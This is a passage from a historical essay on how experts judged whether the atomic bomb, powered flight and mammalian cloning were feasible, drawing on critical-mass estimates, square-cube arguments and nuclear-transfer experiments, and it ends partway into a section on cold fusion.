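Szilard himself was not certain that a bomb was possible. Just after hearing of fission, he wrote that it might lead to large-scale energy and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs", as quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy profile. By his own account, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions, a disagreement they could have had even if they agreed on the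 odds.

### Counting neutrons in the spring of 1939

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Radium inside beryllium gives off slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons that came out when he aimed these at uranium had to come from fission. He and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia on 3 March 1939 and saw fast neutrons that afternoon. Fermi's group found them by a different method, and so did Joliot-Curie's group in Paris.

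Their early counts were rough. The New York experiments suggested about 2 neutrons per fission, while the Paris group published 3.5 in April. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace that the Paris figure was one too high (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). To keep a chain going, half of all neutrons would have to cause another fission if each fission released 2, but only 29% if it released 3.5. Either figure made a chain reaction a serious possibility.

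Fermi changed course within weeks, and in March he agreed to hold back his paper on the neutrons, though he gave up on secrecy once the French had published. He then joined Szilard to test uranium in water. They found that the uranium gave out more neutrons than it absorbed and concluded that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek then visited and pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons. Using less water would not help, because the uranium would then absorb more of them. By July Szilard had worked out that graphite looked much better than water.

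The French paper of 22 April had a faster effect in Europe. According to Badash and colleagues, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office two days later about a possible explosive, and on 29 April a German government conference decided to secure all the uranium in the country. By summer the German army had its own office for nuclear research. In London, George Thomson of Imperial College and Lawrence Bragg of Cambridge alerted the government, and on 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to buy up Belgian uranium. British scientists thought a power source had an even chance of working and a bomb was far less likely, but still worth investigating.

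The French count was 40% too high, but the error probably made little difference, because the correct figure of 2.5 would have raised the same question in Berlin and London.

### Why Bohr, Tizard and Lindemann expected no bomb

On 16 April 1939 Bohr discussed a bomb with Placzek, Eugene Wigner, John Wheeler and others at Princeton. He accepted that pure uranium-235 might explode but thought the idea of separating enough of it preposterous. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. Later that month, at a physics meeting in Washington, he conceded that a new separation method, if it worked well, might yield enough to wreck New York. His dismissal was therefore a claim about what known methods of separating isotopes could achieve.

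Bohr had good reasons for this view. The two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by just over 1%, and in 1939 nobody had separated more than traces of either. He also had no estimate of the critical mass. Wendell Furry of Harvard spoke that month of a ball of uranium-235 a yard across, which would weigh more than seven tonnes. Szilard wrote in March that a fast-neutron bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it.

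In Britain, Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann, who as Lord Cherwell later misjudged the long-range rocket, usually disagreed with Tizard but agreed on this. At Lindemann's urging, Winston Churchill wrote to the Air Secretary in the summer of 1939 that the new explosive might equal existing ones but was unlikely to be much more dangerous. That fairly describes a bomb that depends on slow neutrons, but neither adviser had considered one made of pure uranium-235 that used fast neutrons. When war came in September, British scientists turned to more urgent work and nearly stopped working on uranium.

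### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, worked out a formula for the critical mass in 1939. He hesitated to publish it, but went ahead because a chain reaction in ordinary uranium seemed very unlikely and separating the isotopes improbable. Otto Frisch had joined him at Birmingham that summer. Both were officially enemy aliens, but the authorities considered fission less sensitive than radar and let them work on it.

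According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Frisch came to Peierls's office in February 1940 and asked what would happen if they considered only uranium's lighter isotope. They put their best guesses into the formula and got a critical mass of about 600 grams. They then estimated that the energy released would be enormous, and in March they wrote a secret memorandum for the British government.

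The modern figure for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is 46 kg, nearly 80 times as much. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the error by using the formula that bomb designers adopted in 1943:

r = (π/√3) × f / (n√((ν − 1)σ_Fσ_T))

Here r is the critical radius, n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre, and ν is the number of neutrons per fission. A cross section, σ, is the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, in barns (10⁻²⁴ cm²). σ_F is the cross section for fission, and σ_T is the cross section for nearly all collisions. f is a correction factor equal to 1/(1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σ_F/σ_T). With larger cross sections, a neutron travels less far before it hits a nucleus, so the sphere can be smaller. The mass depends on the cube of the radius, so an error in the radius produces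 a larger percentage error in the mass.

Frisch and Peierls took the fission cross section to be 10 barns, when it is about 1.2. They seem to have relied on a Paris measurement of all collisions in natural uranium and assumed that every collision would cause fission. Correcting only that value in the formula gives a critical mass of about 68 kg.

Bohr and Wheeler's 1939 paper on fission had already reported a better clue, a measurement by Merle Tuve's group in Washington with neutrons too slow to split uranium-238. A reader could use it to work out a cross section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, about a third of the true value. With modern values for everything else, that figure gives a critical mass of roughly half a tonne. If Frisch and Peierls had used it, they might never have written to the government.

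James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed the discrepancy. He also remembered Bohr's view that for fast neutrons the fission cross section should not exceed the physical size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. So 10 was surely too high, and 0.4 looked too low. He and Frisch began measuring it at Liverpool, and by the summer of 1941 the British government's MAUD committee had figures of 1.5 to 2.3 barns. This is how the estimates changed:

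| Estimate for a bare sphere | Fission cross section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD committee, "most likely", 1941 | 2 | 3 | 9 kg |
| MAUD committee, "pessimistic", 1941 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 kg |
| Oppenheimer, April 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 kg |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 kg |

The closest estimates were partly lucky. Oppenheimer's 1943 estimate of the critical mass used a cross section that was too high, which lowered the result, and a neutron count that was too low, which raised it.

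Frisch and Peierls correctly judged that a bomb was feasible, although their estimate of the uranium-235 it required was badly wrong. Their conclusion had a lot of room for error because a bomber could carry a weapon containing 46 kg of uranium-235 as well as one containing 0.6 kg, and surrounding the uranium with a material that reflects neutrons cuts the amount needed by more than half. Their main advance was to consider fast neutrons in the pure isotope, which lowered the estimate from tons to kilograms. But in March 1940 they could not know how much room for error they had. The Liverpool and Birmingham measurements gave their conclusion a sound basis a year later.

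The MAUD committee concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. That October James Chadwick told two American visitors that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction "if pure 235U could be made available". This condition mattered a great deal because Bohr had thought separating the isotopes was hopeless.

Wellerstein told Grace that American officials had by then decided that reactors were probably feasible and bombs probably too difficult. According to Ord, their uranium programme had gone two years without considering a fast-neutron bomb of uranium-235. The chairman of its committee filed the British report away and did not show it to his scientists until Mark Oliphant flew over from Birmingham to ask why nobody had replied. In November a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kg.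 Despite this wide range, it judged the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction" from theory and experiment could be.

### What Heisenberg thought the critical mass was

Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, gave different figures to different people. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, collects them:

| When | Figure for uranium-235 | Evidence |
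|---|---|---|
| Around 1942 | A few kilograms | Memoirs of the physicist Manfred von Ardenne |
| Spring 1942 | 10 to 100 kg | Unsigned army report, perhaps using his estimate |
| June 1942 | About the size of a pineapple | His reported answer to Field Marshal Milch |
| During the war | 50 kg | Hahn's recollection in August 1945 |
| 6 August 1945 | Two tons | British transcripts of secretly recorded talk |

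Heisenberg gave the last figure at Farm Hall, the English country house where the British were holding ten German scientists. When the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima, he did not believe it, because he could not imagine that the Americans had two tons of uranium-235. Hahn asked why Heisenberg had once told him that 50 kg was needed, and Heisenberg answered evasively. On 14 August he presented a correct theory of the bomb in a lecture to his fellow prisoners.

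Historians and physicists still disagree about what Heisenberg knew. Hans Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, concluded from the transcripts that in 1945 Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass and so had not been working on a bomb. Mark Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argued that the project was a weapons programme and that the team "knew what it was doing". A letter in Nature, *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999), disputes a central piece of Walker's evidence, the small critical mass given in the 1942 army report. It agrees with the historian Paul Rose that this figure was a passing speculation about plutonium.

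Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg for twenty years and writes in his defence, thinks Heisenberg had made only a rough estimate and had forgotten it by 1945. Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz found that Heisenberg's calculations for the army end one step before a numerical result. Meyer suggested that Heisenberg remembered the small figure in 1945 but hid it, hoping to bargain with what he knew.

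The simplest explanation is that he had never calculated the number carefully. This would explain both why the figures varied so widely and how he could produce the right theory in about a week once he had a reason to. For Meyer's idea to hold, he must have been hiding what he knew from Hahn, a colleague who had already heard the smaller figure.

Estimates of the critical mass may not have decided the German project's fate. If the army report did mean uranium-235, its range of 10 to 100 kg was about as good as the American range of 2 to 100 kg. By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and was beyond Germany's means during the war, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. German leaders accepted this and in 1942 limited the work to a small reactor. Heisenberg was wrong about what the enemies' industry could do, though his judgment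 about Germany cannot be tested.

### The pile, and the cost of the bomb

Meanwhile Fermi was trying to get a chain reaction in natural uranium and graphite. He could have calculated k by measuring three quantities separately and multiplying them, but each measurement could be off by 20%, giving a combined error of about 35%, too large to tell 0.9 from 1.1. His group therefore built a large stack of graphite bricks with cans of uranium oxide among them and measured k for the whole arrangement. In 1941 they got 0.87. They now knew how much they had to raise k, and they looked for whatever was wasting neutrons. They removed the tin cans and obtained purer uranium and graphite.

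*Enrico Fermi and the Dawn of the Nuclear Age* (Dambeck, 2016) recounts that 49 scientists gathered under the stands of a disused Chicago football field on 2 December 1942, where the latest pile reached a self-sustaining reaction in mid-afternoon. Its k was 1.0006, at which a chain reaction takes about 1,150 generations to double, compared with one generation when k is 2.

The pile was the first demonstration of a nuclear chain reaction. It also provided a way to make kilograms of plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium far more easily than they can separate one uranium isotope from another. Badash and colleagues write that the pile gave confidence that no law of nature was likely to prevent a bomb. But the pile ran on slow neutrons, so it did not test the fast-neutron reaction a bomb needs, and it did not show how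 to separate uranium-235 by the kilogram.

That same autumn Vannevar Bush estimated that a bomb would cost $400 million and that production would start around the end of 1944. It cost $2 billion, and the first bomb was ready in July 1945. Bush was nearly right about the date, though Wellerstein calls this partly a coincidence, because the project did not follow Bush's plan. According to Ord, about 60% of the money went on separating isotopes. The Americans gave up on using centrifuges for this, but small teams got them working after the war, and they proved about 50 times as efficient as the methods the Americans had chosen.

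Bohr was right that isotope separation was the main obstacle and that it would take an enormous effort. He overestimated that effort, since the project employed about one American in a thousand at its peak, and he wrongly assumed that no country would undertake it. Bush had far more information, but his cost estimate was still off by a factor of five.

Doubts about the chain reaction were easier to settle because the doubters could say which measurement would change their minds. Fermi needed a count of neutrons, and James Chadwick needed a cross section. Bohr's objection was not tied to any such measurement, and the only way to test it fully was to build the factories. The US Army took over the project in August 1942, four months before the pile ran, and the larger spheres of enriched uranium did not reach Los Alamos until April 1945.

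## Reasoning from scaling laws: powered flight, 1888 to 1903

A generation before fission, critics of the flying machine argued that a machine large enough to carry a man could not fly, because a machine's weight increases faster than its wing area as it gets bigger. This scaling law is correct, and the engineer Octave Chanute accepted it, but in 1894 he used measurements to reach the opposite conclusion.

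### The square-cube argument

In 1888 the American geologist Joseph LeConte argued from animals, in three steps:

1. No flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds, so nature seems to have reached a limit there.
2. Muscle is a better motor than any engine, so the limit for a machine cannot be higher than the limit for a bird.
3. A machine that carries a man and an engine must weigh several times fifty pounds, so it cannot fly.

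Newcomb made the scaling argument geometrically in his September 1901 article. If two flying machines are alike except that one is twice as large in every dimension, the larger one has eight times the volume, so it weighs eight times as much. But its wings have only four times the area, so each square foot must hold up twice the load. Its engine would give more than four times the power but less than eight. The builder could save weight by making the parts thinner, but would then lose strength.

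Newcomb saw the same pattern in animals. He noted that most fliers are tiny insects and that the largest, the condor, was said to struggle to fly after a large meal. He concluded that the first successful flying machine would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker, and will carry nothing heavier than an insect". He therefore said that a machine to carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force".

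He described a metal that, in a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size comes close in weight, at about 1.1 tonnes, but it would flop. The idea that flight required a new material was already old. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, from 1869, called for a structure as strong, stiff and light as a goose quill, and concluded that men would not fly until somebody discovered one.

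Newcomb's prediction about the watchmaker was out of date when he made it. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-driven model more than half a mile. The model weighed about 25 pounds and carried nobody.

### The missing variable was speed

Newcomb's comparison works only if both machines fly at the same speed. The force of air on a surface grows with the square of the speed, which Edme Mariotte and Christiaan Huygens had found by experiment in the seventeenth century, according to *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter in a NASA history of aerodynamics. For a wing of a given shape, held at a given angle,

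lift = k × S × v²

where S is the wing area, v is the speed, and k depends on the air and the shape and angle of the wing. If a builder doubles every dimension, the weight goes up eight times and S goes up four times. To make up the difference v² has to double, so the larger machine must fly √2 times as fast, or about 1.4 times.

Chanute's figures for birds follow this rule. A swallow has 3.62 square feet of wing per pound of weight and a male duck has 0.44, so the duck's wings carry about eight times the load per square foot. Chanute treated the wings as flat plates tilted at 3 degrees and calculated that the swallow needs a speed of 23 miles an hour and the duck 66. The duck's speed is 2.9 times the swallow's, roughly the square root of eight.

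Newcomb knew that lift increases with speed. In the last chapter of his 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he explained that a tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough, and that one ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. A few pages later he called the square-cube law a "more fundamental" difficulty and illustrated it with a machine that fit in a watch-case and could carry one button. He wrote that a copy twice the size could lift no more than four times the total weight, so it would carry two or three buttons and never more than four. But at 1.4 times the speed, the larger machine could lift eight times the weight, including eight buttons, if its engine was powerful enough.

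He also made flight look more dangerous than it had to be by choosing a small, flat wing, which would need to fly at a few hundred feet per second. The Wrights' 1903 machine had curved wings with about five times the area and flew at about 45 feet per second.

The argument still has some force when applied to the engine. The power needed for level flight is drag times speed. If drag stays the same fraction of weight, doubling every dimension multiplies drag by 8 and speed by 1.4, so the machine needs about 11 times the power, or 1.4 times as much per pound. The load on each part of the frame grows eight times while its cross-section grows only four times, so the stress doubles. A faster machine also needs a longer run to take off and is harder to land.

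These penalties are modest. Enlarging Langley's 25-pound model to 750 pounds, about the weight of the Wright machine with its pilot, would have made each dimension 3.1 times as large and required about 1.8 times the speed and 1.8 times the power per pound. Between 1890 and 1894, the power per pound of the lightest steam engines rose at least fivefold. Designers could correctly infer from the square-cube law that flight would be harder for larger machines, but not at what size it would become impossible. To work that out, they needed numbers for engines, wings and frames, and Newcomb gave hardly any.

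A designer can also avoid the law by changing the design as the machine gets larger. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a large machine could work like many small ones joined together. Newcomb granted this and suggested that ten thousand of his tiny machines might lift a man, but he asked how anyone would combine their forces. The Wrights stacked one wing above another, which is a simple way to add area without making each wing longer.

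Newcomb made better use of scaling with balloons. A balloon's lift is proportional to its volume, so doubling its dimensions gives eight times the lift for four times the air resistance at the same speed. In the 1906 chapter he recommended an airship at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long, possibly with a skin of thin steel. German airships were carrying paying passengers by 1910, and the Hindenburg of 1936 was 804 feet long. He was right that large airships would work, though he had expected them to succeed because aeroplanes could not.

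### LeConte's revision

LeConte revised his view in 1894, after Langley's experiments on moving plates. Langley had held up as much as 209 pounds per horsepower with a plate tilted at only 2 degrees. He also found that a plate needs less power at higher speed, because it can then fly at a flatter angle. This counted directly against the idea that a heavy machine was bound to fail, since going faster might save power instead of using more. (The saving applies to the plate itself. The resistance of a frame, an engine and a pilot grows with speed.)

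The second step of LeConte's argument had also failed by then. Chanute estimated that a bird's flight muscles weigh about 20 pounds for each horsepower they produce in ordinary flight, but only 5 or 6 pounds during take-off. The lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, so LeConte had been right that muscle was better. By 1894 Lawrence Hargrave in Australia had an engine that weighed 10.7 pounds per horsepower, and Hiram Maxim in England had one that weighed 8. Both produced at least about twice as much power for their weight as muscle does in ordinary flight.

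These results justified dropping the fifty-pound limit for machines, but not predicting success, because a plate in an experiment does not have to take off, keep its balance or land. Newcomb had the same evidence but still thought the square-cube law might be insurmountable. He repeated Langley's finding about speed and power and mentioned that Maxim's machine had risen from its track.

### Chanute's ten problems

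Chanute had spent years collecting accounts of attempts to fly, nearly all of them failures. In 1894 he concluded that they had failed for many different reasons, so he divided flight into ten problems and judged each separately.

| Problem | Chanute's judgment in 1894 |
|---|---|
| Air resistance and lift | Approximately known |
| Motor | Steam engines light enough for a start |
| Propulsion | Solved, by screw propellers or beating wings |
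| Type of machine | Fixed wings probably best |
| Wing area | Depends on speed; keep within the range of fast birds |
| Materials | Uncertain; perhaps bamboo, light wood and steel |
| Balance | The most important and difficult problem left |
| Steering | Might give trouble, but solvable |
| Taking off anywhere | Unsolved |
| Landing safely anywhere | Unsolved, and probably among the last to be solved |

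He chose fixed wings by comparing how heavy an engine each type of machine could carry. From tests of models, he estimated that fixed wings could hold up 100 pounds per horsepower. The frame and pilot would take up about half of that, leaving 50 pounds for a one-horsepower motor with its fuel and fittings. Flapping wings might also carry 100 pounds, but the constant reversal of strain would require a heavier frame and leave only 25 pounds. Lifting screws, as in a helicopter, carried 45 pounds and left 15. Since Hargrave's and Maxim's engines weighed 8 to 11 pounds per horsepower, fixed wings offered a wide margin.

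Chanute's estimate for fixed wings was somewhat generous. He thought he could "safely conclude" that they would carry 100 pounds per horsepower, but the five results he gave for complete models averaged 85, and only one reached 100. The share of the weight left for the motor was an estimate, as he admitted, because nobody had built a successful machine to weigh.

He used the square-cube law to decide how big the first machine should be. The frame makes up a greater share of the weight in larger machines, so he based his calculation on the smallest useful size, one that carries a single person. LeConte and Newcomb had used the same law to rule that size out.

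He concluded that none of the ten problems now looked impossible to solve. Once somebody solved the problem of balance, he thought, people could hope to fly, "perhaps at no very distant day", on fixed curved wings, using the wind at first and a motor later.

### Chanute's forecast and the 1903 machine

The Wright machine of December 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. It had about 510 square feet of wing and a petrol motor that weighed around 180 pounds and produced about 12 horsepower. The figure for its speed comes from the telegram that Orville sent his father, which *The Achievement of Flight* reproduces.

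| Quantity | Chanute, 1894 | Wright machine, 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight carried per horsepower | 100 lb | About 62 lb |
| Share of weight for the motor | Half, including fuel and fittings | About a quarter, for the motor alone |
| Motor weight per horsepower | Up to 50 lb | About 15 lb |
| Wing area per pound | 0.44 to 3.62 sq ft | About 0.68 sq ft |
| Speed needed to stay up | 20 to 40 mph | 31 mph |

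Chanute was too optimistic about both lift and frame weight. If each horsepower lifts 62 pounds and a quarter of that is available for the motor, his limit on motor weight falls from 50 pounds per horsepower to about 15. Hargrave's and Maxim's engines would still have met it, but with little weight to spare for fuel and water. His conclusion held despite a large error, as Frisch and Peierls's did with critical mass, because the estimate was so far from the limit. Chanute could see more of that margin in advance than they could, because he knew what existing engines weighed.

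In a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Newcomb's paper*, William Beaty recalled an article which found that Newcomb's main mistake was failing to foresee light petrol engines, and that even an efficient steam engine might have been enough for flight. Chanute's numbers are consistent with the point about steam. Chanute had also mentioned that a gas or petroleum engine might turn out better.

Taking off and landing anywhere, the problems Chanute expected to solve last, were still unsolved in 1903. The Wrights avoided them by starting from a rail and landing on sand, with the help of a strong wind. In a 21-mile-an-hour headwind, a machine flying through the air at 31 miles an hour crosses the ground at about 10. This low ground speed was part of the answer to Newcomb's question about how a flyer could ever stop.

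Chanute's longer-range forecasts were less accurate. He expected flying machines to carry at most three to ten passengers, and never to carry even light freight at a cost close to that of ships and trains. He based the passenger limit on the square-cube law, which was a version of Newcomb's mistake. Each square foot of a Boeing 747's wing supports about a hundred times as much weight as the Wright machine's did, because the 747 flies about eighteen times as fast, though in thinner air. Chanute had predicted eventual speeds of 100 to 150 miles an hour.

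### Balance, and the Wrights' own doubts

Chanute found that almost every practical trial had failed because the machine lost its balance. He knew of two ways to stop a machine rolling sideways, angling the wings upward or adding a keel, and he hoped for a design that would steady itself. But he also wrote that a machine must always be "under intelligent control", and that an operator could learn to control one as a glider before anyone added a motor.

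The Wrights took this second approach. According to *The Achievement of Flight*, they learned to fly their gliders before they fitted an engine, and they controlled the machine by deflecting the surfaces of the wings and tail, as Wilbur had seen birds do. Chanute had identified the right problem and a good way to work on it but had not foreseen this solution.

Wilbur Wright agreed with him about what remained to be done. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a paper he read to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, Wright said that men already knew how to build wings that would carry an engine and a pilot, and engines light enough to drive them. Only balance and steering were left, he said, and once someone solved those problems, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". Newcomb published the article in which he asked for a new metal the same month.

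In private Wilbur had been much gloomier that summer. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces, he said that in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, he had told Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn* gives a more extreme version from their biographer Fred C. Kelly, in which Wilbur said on the way home from the 1901 gliding trials that man would not fly in a thousand years.

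Wilbur's own version is the better evidence, though he was recalling a conversation from seven years earlier in a speech where a big contrast made a good story. The remark need not contradict the Chicago paper, because someone could believe that only one problem remained and still expect it to take fifty years to solve.

The 1901 trials had also cast doubt on Chanute's claim that engineers could now calculate lift "with some confidence of not going far wrong". The brothers learned that they could not rely on their predecessors' work, and that winter they measured the lift of small wings in their own wind tunnel. According to Kelly, Orville said long afterwards that finding the earlier work unreliable was encouraging in a way, because it meant that people needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible.

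Wilbur told the audience in Paris that the mistake had shocked him into giving up prediction. But that January, in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he had stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel eighteen months after the letter. French builders had seen Wilbur fly by then, so Blériot's flight is not a clean test of the forecast.

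### Newcomb and Langley in the autumn of 1903

Langley had meanwhile built a full-sized machine, essentially an enlarged version of his models. It weighed about as much as the Wrights' machine and had a far better engine, which produced about 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as theirs. On 7 October 1903 he tried to launch it from a catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac River, and it fell into the water. He tried again on 8 December (pictured at the front of Vivian and Marsh, 1921, *A History of Aeronautics*) and failed again, nine days before the Wrights flew.

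Langley considered these failures launching accidents in a long series of experiments. Others have suspected that the frame was too weak, a danger when a builder enlarges a small machine without redesigning it. Either way, he had a light engine, and neither failure was evidence that flight required a new force.

Newcomb's second article came out in The Independent, a weekly magazine, on 22 October, between the two trials. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary, called his outlook "very gloomy" and repeated the example of the tiny machine and its buttons. He also asked whether flight might belong with squaring the circle among problems people can never solve, partly because so many had tried and failed. But he added, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion from any past experience." He thought it "quite likely"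 that people in the twentieth century would find natural forces that would let them fly between continents.

When he reused the article in his 1906 book, he dropped the qualification and reduced "quite likely" to "not impossible". The Wrights had flown 24 miles the previous October, but few people knew because the brothers were still working out of public view.

### Dating the famous dismissals

It is safest to date Newcomb's sentence about "no possible combination of known substances" to 1906. Today in Science History gives his 1906 book as the source, and Beaty also dates it to 1906. The sentence is often dated to 1903, which makes it look like a forecast that failed within weeks. It does not appear in his 1901 article, but he may have written it in 1903, because he says in the book's preface that the chapter came mainly from The Independent and partly from McClure's. If he wrote it in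 1906, he was declaring long flights impossible after the Wrights had made one.

In the same passage, Newcomb asked for a substance "a hundred times as strong as steel". In 1911 Scientific American contrasted this with Harry Atwood's flight from St. Louis to New York in a machine of metal, wood and canvas. According to Today in Science History, there is no known source for another line often attributed to Newcomb and dated 1902, that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

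The physicist Lord Kelvin is famously quoted as saying in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but Today in Science History marks the line as a misquotation because nobody has found an authentic source for it. The University of St Andrews includes it in a collection of his quotations, with that year but no source.

Kelvin did doubt that people would fly. In 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". In the spring of 1902 he told an interviewer that no balloon, aeroplane or glider would be a practical success. He was wrong about the aeroplane, but the invented quotation turns his doubts about what inventors would achieve into a claim about what is possible.

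## Reasoning from failed attempts: mammalian cloning, cold fusion and fusion power

Newcomb suspected that flight might be impossible partly because so many people had tried and failed. Chanute looked at many of the same failures and asked why each had happened. Chanute's approach was better because a failed attempt is evidence against feasibility only to the extent that it would have been likely to succeed if the technology were feasible.

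Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, each of ten independent attempts has a 20% chance of succeeding. Even if the technology is possible, all ten attempts would fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so ten failures should lower the probability that it is possible from 50% to about 10%. Now suppose that all ten attempts use the same method, and that there is a 50% chance this method cannot work even if another one can. Ten failures then lower the probability only to about 36%, and no number of further failures with the same method could lower it below a third.

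### Cloning mammals

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, a biologist replaces the nucleus of an egg cell with one from another animal's cell and tries to make the egg develop. Robert Briggs and Thomas King did this with frogs in 1952. Kind and Schnieke report in *Cloning Mammals* that nuclei from early frog embryos produced normal larvae, but nuclei from later embryos did not. Most biologists came to think that a cell permanently loses the ability to form a whole animal as it specializes, perhaps because its DNA changes. But newts can regrow a lost leg from specialized cells, so some researchers suspected that the technique was at fault.

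McGrath and Solter (1984) ran the most systematic test in mammals, reported in *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*. They replaced the nuclei of one-cell mouse embryos (zygotes) with nuclei from embryos of different ages, then watched whether the embryos grew in a dish into a ball of dozens of cells. This happened in 95% of embryos given nuclei from other one-cell embryos, 19% of those given nuclei from two-cell embryos, and none of those given nuclei from four-cell, eight-cell or older embryos.

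The 95% success rate showed that the surgery did little harm, so McGrath and Solter had good reason to blame the older nuclei. They concluded that "the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible". This is an in-principle claim, but their evidence supported only the known-means claim that older nuclei fail when put into mouse zygotes.

Steen Willadsen had already cloned sheep when McGrath and Solter's paper came out. Three lambs, each grown from one cell of an eight-cell embryo, had been born a few months earlier in 1984, though he did not publish the result until 1986. He had put the cells into unfertilized eggs, whereas McGrath and Solter had used zygotes because unfertilized mouse eggs were too fragile to survive the procedure.

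The difference is probably due to substances in the egg that can reset a nucleus to its embryonic state. In a zygote, the nuclei from the egg and sperm have taken up many of these substances, so removing the nuclei removes the substances too. Campbell, Alberio and colleagues point out in *Cloning* that zygotes were also poor recipients in pigs. The failures in this second species had the same cause, so they were not independent evidence that cloning was impossible, though they might have looked like it.

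McGrath and Solter did look for a flaw in their method. In *Nucleocytoplasmic interactions in the mouse embryo*, a later review, they worried they had inserted the nuclei too late, so they tried again with eggs that had just started to develop. Of 198 eggs that received nuclei from 8- to 16-cell embryos, 57% never divided and 31% divided only once. About 3% reached the eight-cell stage or later, but McGrath and Solter could not be sure these had grown from the transferred nuclei. They acknowledged Willadsen's lambs and suggested that sheep might differ from mice. By 1993 other researchers had shown that nuclei from eight-cell mouse embryos could support full development in suitable unfertilized eggs.

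Ian Wilmut of the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, took up cloning after hearing in a Dublin bar in 1987 that Willadsen had cloned calves from more developed embryos, as Philippidis recounts in *"Eureka Moment" Helped Researchers Make History 20 Years Ago*. Like Willadsen, Wilmut and Keith Campbell used unfertilized eggs. When an electric pulse activates an egg, it starts copying its DNA even if the new nucleus has already done so, and a second copying damages the chromosomes. The Roslin group therefore starved the donor cells for five days, cutting the serum in their culture from 10% to 0.5%, so that they stopped dividing before copying their DNA.

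This produced two lambs from cultured embryo cells in 1995 and then Dolly, born on 5 July 1996, from a mammary cell of a six-year-old ewe. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, reported these numbers for the adult cells:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Eggs fused with a mammary cell | 277 |
| Embryos that developed far enough to transfer | 29 |
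| Ewes that received embryos | 13 |
| Pregnancies | 1 |
| Live lambs | 1 |

That is a success rate of 0.36% per fused egg, though one lamb is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate was 0.36%, a group that stopped after 100 eggs would have had a 70% chance of getting no lamb, even with a method that worked. Alberio and Wolf (2021), in *25th ANNIVERSARY OF CLONING BY SOMATIC-CELL NUCLEAR TRANSFER*, still describe the overall efficiency as low.

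Several prominent scientists thought Dolly was a fraud or a mistake. Some suggested that a fetal cell had got into the culture, since the donor ewe had been pregnant, and Wilmut and colleagues themselves could not rule out that the donor cell was a rare unspecialized one. In July 1998 an independent analysis confirmed that Dolly's DNA matched that of the mammary cells. The same day, a team in Hawaii reported cloning an adult mouse, the species McGrath and Solter had worked with.

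### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) in place of ordinary hydrogen. The deuterium collected in an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. Fleischmann and Pons reported more heat than they could explain by chemistry, in some cases over ten watts per cubic centimetre of palladium.

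Physicists could check the claim by counting neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they do one of two things about equally often. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give the energies:

- Deuterium + deuterium → tritium + proton, releasing 4.03 MeV
- Deuterium + deuterium → helium-3 + neutron, releasing 3.27 MeV

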